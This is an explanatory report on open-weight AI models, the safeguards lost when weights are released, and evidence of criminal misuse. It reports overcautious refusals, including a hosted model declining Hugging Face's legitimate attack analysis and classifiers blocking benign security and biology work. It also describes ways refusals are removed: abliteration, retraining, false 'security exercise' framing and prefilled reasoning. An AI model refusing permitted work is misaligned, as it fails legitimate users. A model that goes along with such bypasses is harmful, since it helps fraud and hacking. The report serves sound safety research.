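# Open-weight AI models, their missing safeguards and their misuse by criminals

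## Open-weight models, hosted models and what counts as criminal misuse

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers, and after that cannot watch what people do with their copies, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. With ChatGPT and Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights, and customers send requests to the companies' servers. Security firms, journalists and legislators have warned that criminals take advantage of this difference. Their evidence includes traces of real attacks, laboratory tests and counts of files on a website, and readers need to know a few terms to judge it.

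### Weights and what it means to publish them

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers in that calculation. A program that estimates a flat's rent by multiplying its floor area by 20 has one weight, the 20. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Developers find the weights by training, which means running the program on many examples and adjusting the weights until the output improves. The result is a set of files that are easy to copy. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded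 it.

Many people loosely call such models "open source". In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert reserves that term for models whose developers also release the training data and code. In the rent example, open weights give a stranger only the 20, while open source also gives them the list of flats and rents and the program that calculated the 20 from it. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, is open source in this sense; Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia releases much of the data but not all of it. The Open Source Initiative argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that weights alone do not let people properly study or modify a system. The distinction matters less for questions of crime, because the weights are enough to run a model and change how it behaves.

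### Hosted models, self-hosting and refusals

A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a company's servers. They use it through a chat page or through software that sends requests to an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. For example, a shop's website uses a hosted model through an API when it passes a customer's question to OpenAI and displays the reply. Every request passes through the servers of the company hosting the model, so that company can record it, block it or close the account behind it.

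Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware that the user owns, rents or has taken over. A hospital that summarises patient notes with a model on its own server is self-hosting, and so is a fraudster who runs a model on a hacked computer. Some self-hosters leave their machines open to strangers, and researchers scan the internet to count these machines.

A hosted model can later become open-weight. Moonshot put its newest flagship on its own website and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. Some people also use open-weight models without downloading them. OpenRouter is a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source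 ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) on OpenRouter in a single week of November. All of that traffic went through somebody's servers. Knowing only that a criminal "used Kimi" is therefore not enough to tell whether a company could have noticed.

The system prompt is one of two things that shape how a model responds to a request before any outside filter is applied. It is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before any user writes to it. An airline might write, "You are a booking assistant. Discuss only flights." On a hosted service, these instructions are written by the company or by a business that buys access from it. Someone who runs a model themselves can write whatever instructions they like.

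The other is refusal training. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes how companies employ large numbers of workers to teach models which requests to decline. A model with this training will normally refuse to write an email that poses as a bank and collects passwords. The training is imperfect. Some users have got models to comply with harmful requests by phrasing them as poems, and others complain that models refuse innocent ones. The training also works by adjusting the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

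### Who releases open-weight models, and who wants them

In Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases, all four entries for 2023 come from American or French companies, starting with Meta's LLaMA in February. All four for 2026 are Chinese: three versions of GLM, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and Kimi K3. The timeline stops in August, so it omits Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October and which is by a wide margin the strongest American open-weight model. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that more than twenty Chinese models would have outranked the best Western one if Meta and the American startup Reflection had not announced new models that month. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and the French company Mistral also release open-weight models.

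Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarised the report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The name of a model that turns up in a criminal case may therefore be a poor guide to who trained it.

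Download figures don't count people, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports, from Hugging Face data, that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the site's downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. People's Daily Online gives a worldwide total of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese models. In the Hugging Face report, models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion for 1 percent. Many models with under a billion parameters sort or compare text and could not write a convincing letter.

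Most reasons for wanting an open-weight model are ordinary. One is privacy, since a model on a company's own machines sends no data outside. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of open models, reports that Airbnb's chief executive gave this reason for the firm's use of Chinese models. Another is cost. The Open Source Initiative cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20 percent of usage but only 4 percent of revenue. Control matters to firms that want to retrain a model for a narrow job. The Chinese screen manufacturer BOE built its factory model on open ones, and a group in Singapore adapted Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Researchers want the weights so they can examine and alter them directly, which no API allows.

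Some lawful users want a model because it refuses less. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators first tried Claude, which declined much of the work because its safeguards treated analyzing an attack the same as launching one. They made more progress with a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the episode to argue that strict safeguards have security drawbacks of their own. One case can't show how common the problem is, but it means that demand for a permissive model is weak evidence of criminal demand.

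Licences do little to prevent criminal misuse. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, and Qwen uses the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Both let people use, modify and resell the model. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its models. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, and a person already committing fraud has little reason to worry about breach of contract.

### What hardware a model needs

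To run at a usable speed, a model has to fit in a computer's fast memory, and the space it takes is roughly the number of weights times the size of each. Developers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. According to Google, the version of its open-weight Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights takes 69.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 17.5 at 4 bits, which is small enough for a good graphics card in a home computer. The smallest Gemma 4 model, in a form for phones, takes about 1.1 gigabytes.

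Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The model uses only 104 billion of them at each step, but all of them have to be in memory because which ones it uses keeps changing. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre processors and says that the model barely fits on them. With B200 processors, the minimum is sixteen.

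Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now strip the refusals from a model on their own machine. That is plausible for small models, but the figures above show it can't be true of Kimi K3. A petty fraudster who wanted a model of that size would have to rent a server or buy access from a company that hosts the model, so there would again be a business that might notice the misuse.

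### Crime for gain

In this report, criminal misuse means using AI models to make money through scams, other kinds of fraud, and hacking. A scammer might use a model to keep up thirty false romances at once, or to write an invoice in the style of a real supplier. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, might use a model to write or repair its code.

State espionage and terrorism raise different problems from fraud, though writers often treat all three together. An intelligence service has a budget and trained staff and can spend months on one target, so losing access to a free model may hinder it very little. With terrorism, the fear is that a model will give one person dangerous knowledge, so a single case could matter enormously. Fraud depends on high volume and thin margins, so a tool that makes each message slightly cheaper or more convincing can matter even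 if the criminal learns nothing new from it. The losses are spread over many victims.

To show how people use altered models, the NPR report groups together accounts on X that made pornography, a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about researching explosives, and an exchange on a cybercrime forum about scam calls. Only the last concerns crime for gain. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a state-backed group that steals money for its government. In those cases, the aim of the particular operation is a better guide than the identity of the group. The July break-in at Hugging Face does not count as criminal misuse, because no criminal directed it.

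### Four questions for any claim of misuse

A claim that criminals are misusing open-weight models bundles together several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Is a model available without working safeguards?
2. Is it good enough to help?
3. Have criminals used it?
4. Did it add harm beyond the alternatives?

Availability is the easiest to establish, since anyone can download a model and see whether it refuses a harmful request. Testing whether the model is good enough requires a realistic task, because a model that agrees to write malicious code may write code that does not run. How good it needs to be also depends on the crime. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report, cited by NPR. That gap may matter for finding new software flaws but hardly at all for writing a fraudulent letter asking for money.

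Establishing that criminals have used a model requires a trace of an actual crime, such as a model file on a seized computer or malicious software that contains instructions for a model. Forum posts are weaker evidence. In the exchange that NPR describes, one user asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing them. The exchange is evidence of interest, but whether anybody then made a call is unknown. Misuse is hard to detect because a self-hosted model works without an internet connection and sends its developer no record, so a lack of known cases could mean either that misuse is rare or that it has gone undetected.

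The last question is how much harm a model adds beyond what the same criminals would have done with other tools, which is called its marginal effect. Suppose a gang defrauds 50 people a month with the help of a downloaded model. Without it, the gang would have disguised its requests to a hosted chatbot and defrauded 45. The model's marginal effect is 5 victims a month, although the gang used it in all 50 cases. This question often goes unanswered because researchers can't observe the 45 directly and have to estimate it.

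Findings about which models are available and what they will write can be misreported as findings about criminal use. Suppose a security company counts 4,000 models on a public site that are advertised as never refusing a request. Its staff download twenty and ask each for an email that pretends to be from a bank, and eighteen write one. A newspaper might report the study under the headline "Crime gangs arm themselves with 4,000 uncensored AI models", although the study did not examine whether criminals use them.

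The study provides sound evidence about the models' availability but little about their capability, because nobody checked whether the emails would fool a customer or improve on the templates that fraudsters already share. It contains no evidence about gangs. The 4,000 figure is a count of files, many of which may be near-copies that hardly anyone has downloaded, and the only people known to have requested a fraudulent email are the company's own staff. The words "arm themselves" came from the headline writer. "Researchers find 4,000 AI models advertised as never refusing" would have been accurate. To justify the original headline, the company would have needed to find a gang that had one of those models.

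## Comparing the safeguards of a hosted model and a downloaded one

A downloaded copy of a model keeps at most two of the many safeguards that the hosted version has: gaps that the developer deliberately left in its knowledge, and its training to refuse harmful requests. The others run on the hosting company's servers or rely on its customer records, so they are not in the files that people download.

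### Eleven layers of protection

The table lists the safeguards roughly in the order they take effect, from when the training data is prepared to when a company switches the model off.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who runs it on a hosted service | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The developer leaves out texts that teach a dangerous skill | The developer, before training | Most of the effect, though users can supply the missing knowledge |
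| Refusal training | Extra training gives the model a habit of declining harmful requests | The developer, before release | The habit, until somebody trains it away |
| System prompt | Standing instructions come before the user's text | The developer or a business customer | Nothing, because whoever runs the copy writes the instructions |
| Classifiers | Separate programs check requests and answers and can block them | The hosting company | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy installs some |
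| Identity checks | Customers show who they are before they get access | The hosting company | Nothing |
| Rate limits | A cap restricts how much one account can request in a given time | The hosting company | Nothing, although slow hardware sets a limit of its own |
| Logging | The service stores requests and answers for a time | The hosting company | Only the records that the user chooses to keep |
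| Human investigators | Staff look into suspicious accounts | The hosting company | Nothing, because they have no records to read |
| Account bans | The company shuts out a customer | The hosting company | Nothing, because there is no account |
| Later repair | The company fixes a weakness for all users at once | The hosting company | Nothing for existing copies |
| Withdrawal | The company switches the model off | The hosting company | Nothing for existing copies |

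Classifiers are easy to leave out because they are separate programs from the model. On a hosted service, the company's software sends each request to a classifier and passes it on to the model only if the classifier finds nothing wrong. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Several developers, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and IBM (Granite Guardian), publish classifiers for use with their open models. These are useful to operators who want a filter, such as a school running a model for its pupils, but a fraudster has no reason to install one.

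The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these safeguards as permanent.

### What a developer can build into the weights

Filtering training data is the most durable protection, because users cannot extract information a model never learned. Developers remove dangerous material, such as laboratory methods for growing a virus, from the training texts before training starts. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons. In one of them, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

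Users can also put the knowledge back. One model that had learned nothing about biological threats still answered questions on them well when researchers pasted a textbook or scientific paper into the request. Users can also retrain the model. Some filtered models withstand thousands of steps of retraining, but Casper and colleagues note that even that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable texts to train on might be harder than the retraining itself.

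Filtering has a more basic problem with crime, because criminal and legitimate uses often depend on the same knowledge or skills. Attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge of software flaws, and whether a developer can remove one use without the other is an open question. Fraud requires hardly any specialized knowledge that a developer could remove. A model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and no developer would remove its ability to write letters.

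The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which people with the weights can undo. Researchers have tried to make refusals and other limits harder to train away. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining when outsiders test them, and conclude that such techniques can at most make tampering laborious.

### Claude Fable 5 and its restricted twin

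Much of the protection on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sits outside the weights. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, and its launch announcement describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has strict safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and went only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure operators. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the model without those safeguards.

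Fable 5's main defence is a set of classifiers. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic later published a detailed list of the hacking-related requests that the classifiers are meant to block. It has four categories:

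- **Prohibited use** includes writing ransomware, stealing data and sending phishing messages that deliver malicious software. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** is work that criminals and professional security testers both do, such as breaking into a network. The classifiers block this too, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly reachable systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Many of these requests get through, but the classifiers stop a large fraction.
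- **Benign use** includes debugging, repairing known flaws and taking malicious software apart to study it. The classifiers should let this through but sometimes block it by mistake.

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Its classifiers work only from text, and a hospital's own security tester can send the same question as someone planning to extort the hospital. The company therefore set the classifiers to block anything that does not look clearly safe. It calls the probably harmless requests they block a "safety margin", and made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

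At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes both dangerous and harmless requests, and the average hides large differences between users. A novelist may never notice the classifiers, while a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, would run into them constantly. Biologists got the weaker model for most of their professional questions. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had expected many false alarms in biology and accepted them because misuse there could be catastrophic. Another safeguard, aimed at the development of advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised, made it visible and warned that more false alarms might follow.

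Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to attack these safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use them at scale. To do this, it keeps records of all traffic on both models for 30 days, including traffic from customers who use them through another company's cloud. It says that it does not train models on these records and that it logs every time a person looks at them.

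Anthropic had to withdraw and repair Fable 5 within days of its launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

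Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because every other model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic could add its new classifier for every user of Fable 5 at once, but nobody can do the same for the copies of Kimi K2.7 that people have already downloaded.

### Access for vetted defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. The programme began in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with that model, according to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic planned a wider programme that security organisations could apply to join. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026),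 OpenAI has a similar programme and gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

Vetting supplies information that a classifier lacks. If Anthropic knows that a customer is a hospital's security team, it can allow the team's request to break into the hospital's network, though it would block the same request from a stranger. But small firms and volunteers who maintain free software may wait a long time for access or never get it. Vetting also works only while the company keeps the weights to itself, because a vetted customer who could copy the model could pass it to anyone.

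### One phishing request, two routes

Take a fraudster who wants an email that looks like a bank's and carries an attachment that steals passwords.

To use Fable 5, the fraudster first needs an account, which the company could refuse to somebody it has banned before. A classifier then checks the request. Phishing that delivers malicious software is on the prohibited list, so the classifier should stop the request and hand it to Opus 4.8, which may also refuse. If clever wording gets the request past the classifier, Fable 5 may still decline. If it complies, a check on its answer may block the email before the fraudster sees it. Even if the email gets through, the company has a record of it for 30 days. Later analysis could flag it and staff could close the account, though by then the email may be in thousands of inboxes.

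These defences are much weaker against a similar email with no attachment that asks the customer to transfer savings to a "safe" account. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malicious software as outside the scope of Fable 5's hacking classifiers, though it says that separate classifiers block some of the topics on that list and that it does not consider others harmful. The model can still refuse, but the fraudster can ask for something innocent-sounding, such as a courteous notice that a customer's account needs attention. Real banks send such notices every day, so nobody could tell the two apart from a single request. If one account requested forty such notices for forty banks in one afternoon, that would look suspicious, and a hosting company could notice because it has the account's requests on file.

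On the self-hosted route, the fraudster downloads a model. The website that stores the files may record the download, but its operator cannot tell what the model is for. A small model runs on the fraudster's laptop, while a large one needs a rented server, whose owner has a payment record but does not normally read what goes through the machine. The fraudster writes the system prompt and installs no classifier.

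Only a refusal by the model could stop the email at this stage. The fraudster can reword the request as often as they like without anyone seeing the failed attempts, or switch to a copy that someone has already modified not to refuse. Any log is on the fraudster's own disk, where police might find it after an arrest.

Both fraudsters still have to send the email, and a spam filter, the bank's fraud department or a wary customer can catch it in either case. Publishing the weights removes only the AI company's chances to step in. But the people who catch the email usually can't tell from its text whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, so they can do little to fill the gap in the evidence.

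### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can apply nearly every safeguard in the table, from identity checks to bans, but how much it does is mostly up to the company.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is available both as a download and on companies' servers. Z.ai says that on its own service it screens risky requests and monitors the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. But other companies can run the same model, and Z.ai's description page, *GLM-5.3*, offers access through outside providers. Under the licence, only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review before they offer the model as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

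Anthropic has more leverage than Z.ai over the companies that resell its models. Because it never released the weights, it can require 30-day storage for any use of Fable 5, whichever company's cloud it runs on. Z.ai has only its licence, which a host outside China might ignore at little risk.

Bans are also weaker. A fraudster banned by one host can open an account with another and get an identical model, perhaps at a lower price. Some hosts may promise not to keep customers' requests, which would appeal to criminals as well as law firms. When a request passes through a reseller, the reseller may know the customer while the host sees only traffic from the reseller, so neither has all the information unless they compare records.

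Where to look for evidence depends on who hosted the model. If a criminal used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, Z.ai may have logs. If the criminal used another host, that host may have logs, but Z.ai won't.

### What a developer can still choose before release

Before it releases the weights, a developer has almost all the options that a hosted model's provider has. It can let a few outsiders test the model, fix the problems they find, or cancel the release. It can also have its own staff retrain the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to learn what criminals could get out of it.

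More technical options exist, but most are impractical so far. A developer can keep part of the model on its own server so that nobody can run the rest alone, but attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part, and constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. A developer can also encrypt the model before publishing it, but Casper and colleagues note that current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. Neither is an open-weight release in the usual sense, so both can serve only as steps towards one. Developers can also try to mark a model so that investigators can recognise its output, but existing marks can become undetectable when someone shrinks or retrains the model.

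Few developers have reported using any of these measures. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded language model families of 2025, taking one from each organisation. The documentation for six families mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation described a test of what happens after harmful retraining, and none mentioned a staged release. The documentation for some families, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of these measures. Some developers may have taken them without reporting it.

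A year later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing after announcing the model on 14 August 2026. It did so because of the model's hacking ability, which Z.ai wrote on its description page had "developed faster than we expected" during training. In the company's own tests, the model matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but was well behind at turning them into attacks. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

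Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during those two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month and a paid API. Both may be right, since according to Reuters, Z.ai said it would start with a select group and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Ordinary customers probably got a screened version at some point before the weights came out.

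After Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, its tiers could restrict only people who used its own service. Anyone with enough hardware could run the full model, and the download page advertised the same hacking skills. Z.ai had acknowledged in advance that it could not control how people used or changed the model.

The delay still gave partners two weeks to use the model to look for flaws before everyone else could, and gave Z.ai a last chance to strengthen the model's refusals or cancel the release. But two weeks is short for organisations that may need months to install updates. Project Glasswing's members had more than four months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of the GLM-5.3 weights. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's defences in most attempts. They argue that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful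 safeguards", but also acknowledge that it can help defenders.

Delaying the release of one model's weights can also leave a related model available to download. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that Z.ai had yet to release the weights of GLM-5.3 but had already released those of a smaller sibling, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. The article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear whether its release made the delay less effective.

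### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everybody. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, because every complete copy works without OpenAI. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for the larger version.

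By early September 2026, little more than a week after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads. It also listed 37 versions that use less memory and three with further training. If Z.ai deleted the page, people who had downloaded the model would still have their copies and could upload them elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version would not help either, because nobody has to install it and criminals would have good reason to keep using the old one.

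Withdrawal could still make a very large model harder to get. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 380 gigabytes at 4 bits each, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. If the main hosting companies agreed to stop offering it, many small-time fraudsters would lose their easiest way of using it. Organised groups that can rent or steal the hardware could still run it. Such an agreement would do very little to restrict a model that runs on a laptop.

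### Private use without a company reading along

The same lack of oversight attracts lawful users, such as the hospital that summarises patient notes on its own server. If the hospital used Fable 5 instead, the notes would go to outside servers and stay there for 30 days.

Some business customers also worry about governments. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* connects Anthropic's 30-day rule with a White House order that invites companies to share new models with the government before release. It calls safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts. The connection is loose, since sharing a model is different from sharing what customers write to it. But a company that stores customers' requests can face a legal demand to hand them over, a risk that doesn't arise if it never receives them.

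AISI lists as another benefit that providers can't change or discontinue a model that people run themselves. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June because of a dispute they had no part in. The control that lets a company cut off criminals also let it cut off every other user. Overcautious classifiers can also block legitimate users, though on a smaller scale. Hugging Face found this when American models refused to help it investigate the July break-in.

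Private use of a model can still be supervised. A bank that runs GLM-5.3 for its staff can install a classifier, keep logs and dismiss an employee who uses the model to write phishing emails, though the model's developer, Z.ai, would not learn of the misuse.

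## Testing whether refusals survive changes to the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove most of its refusals without making it much less capable. Refusal training is the only safeguard against ordinary fraud that stays with a downloaded copy, so researchers have extensively tested how well it survives changes to the model. It is easy to read too much into their results, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give answers that are useless to a criminal.

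### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model gains most of its knowledge and skill in the first and longest stage of training, from enormous amounts of text. Developers add refusals afterwards, in a much shorter stage. This later training changes when the model uses a skill without removing it, so a model that refuses to write a phishing email is still able to write one.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal can depend on a very small part of a model. While a model works on a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers treat each list as a position in space, much as two numbers give a position on a map. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, the team found a single direction in this space that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models answer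 harmful requests they had refused before, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

The team could also make the change permanent by editing the weights, with little effect on the models' other abilities. This kind of edit is now called abliteration. The main alternative is to retrain the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

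Later research suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests too vague to answer. Different kinds of refusal had different directions, and some components of refusal remained after the researchers erased a direction. A research summary in *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that a model's recognition of harm is separate from its tendency to refuse. An altered model may therefore still recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

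Removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to stop a military version of gpt-oss from declining soldiers' questions. Getting it to answer 93 percent of them reduced its performance by an average of 14 percent on military tasks and 5.6 percent on general ones. Scores on a school mathematics test did not fall measurably, but those on a test of truthfulness fell by up to 21.8 percent.

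Some side effects don't show up in exam scores. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested original and altered models from two families on a series of decisions that contained nothing objectionable. The originals refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered models still differed in optimism and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. A fraudster who wants a polite letter would probably never notice such changes, but they could matter more to someone who leaves a model to make many decisions in a row, as in a long hacking operation.

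### How a test works

Researchers give the same harmful requests to the original model and the altered copy, and a grader, usually another program, judges the answers. They also run both models through a standard test of general ability to check whether the alteration damaged the copy. Suppose the original refuses 95 of 100 requests and the copy refuses 5. If they score 60 and 59 percent on the ability test, the alteration removed most of the refusals with little loss of ability. If the copy scores 20 percent, it complies with most harmful requests but is probably too damaged to be useful.

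The simplest graders search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any answer that contains one as a refusal. They would count a fake letter from a bank manager that begins "I'm sorry to tell you that your card has been blocked" as a refusal, and a page of nonsense without any such phrase as compliance. Arditi and colleagues used this method, acknowledged its limits and added a second grader, a model trained to recognise harmful content. Other graders give partial credit for how specific and convincing an answer is. None of these graders tests whether a phishing page works or whether a victim would believe a letter.

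The system prompt can change the result as much as the alteration does. Arditi and colleagues tested an altered version of Llama-2 7B, an early model from Meta, on 159 harmful requests. The model complied with 22.6 percent of them when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 79.9 percent when it didn't. The prompt made hardly any difference to the results for Qwen models. Someone who runs a model can leave the prompt out, so the higher figure is the better guide to misuse.

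### The study of 21 open-weight models

The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI security. The team tried nine ways of tampering with 21 open-weight models and overcame refusals in all of them.

The team tried each kind of tampering on each model with 40 different settings and kept the version that gave the most harmful answers, provided it had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning. The grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how far it complied and how specific and convincing it was. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced an average score above 0.74. The most effective kind averaged 0.84 across the models, and retraining on harmful examples came close, at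 0.82. Even retraining on harmless material raised the scores, so a business that adapts a model to its own work can weaken the refusals by accident.

The exam limit kept broken models out of the results. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced one whose exam score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. A test that counted only refusals might have ranked that version as the most dangerous.

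The scores reflect how well a model answers as well as how often, so they are not percentages of requests. An average of 0.8 could mean that a model answered 80 percent of requests perfectly, or that it answered all of them fairly well. Among the Llama models, the versions trained to follow instructions generally scored higher after tampering than the raw versions. Both refused about equally often, so the difference seems to come from better answers.

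None of the 21 models in the study had more than about 8 billion weights, and five were research versions of a single Llama model with extra defences. GLM-5.3 is roughly ninety times larger than the largest of the 21. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, made the sample sound stronger than it was by describing the models as 21 of the most popular. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two bigger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, and reached scores of 0.86 and 0.93 by retraining them. Size alone evidently did not protect those two, but the study does not show what happens at several hundred billion weights.

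### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is close to the upper end of the size range. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic put it in simulated situations that called for a cyberattack and got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the technique. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks these figures down. Anthropic used three techniques and ran each variant 50 times:

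- The testers told the model that it was taking part in a security exercise, and it complied in 64 percent of runs.
- They supplied the opening of the model's own reasoning, as if it had already decided to go ahead, and it complied in 92 percent.
- They edited the weights to remove the refusals, and it complied in 100 percent.

Only the third technique involves a change to the weights. The first is a lie that anybody can type into a chat window.

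Fifty runs give only a rough estimate. If GLM-5.3 complied in 32 of 50, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 50 to 76 percent. The 100 percent figure also applies only to the simulated situations. In a separate check on clearly harmful requests, the edited model still refused 2 to 12 percent of them, down from more than 90 percent before the edit. It did no worse than the original on science questions.

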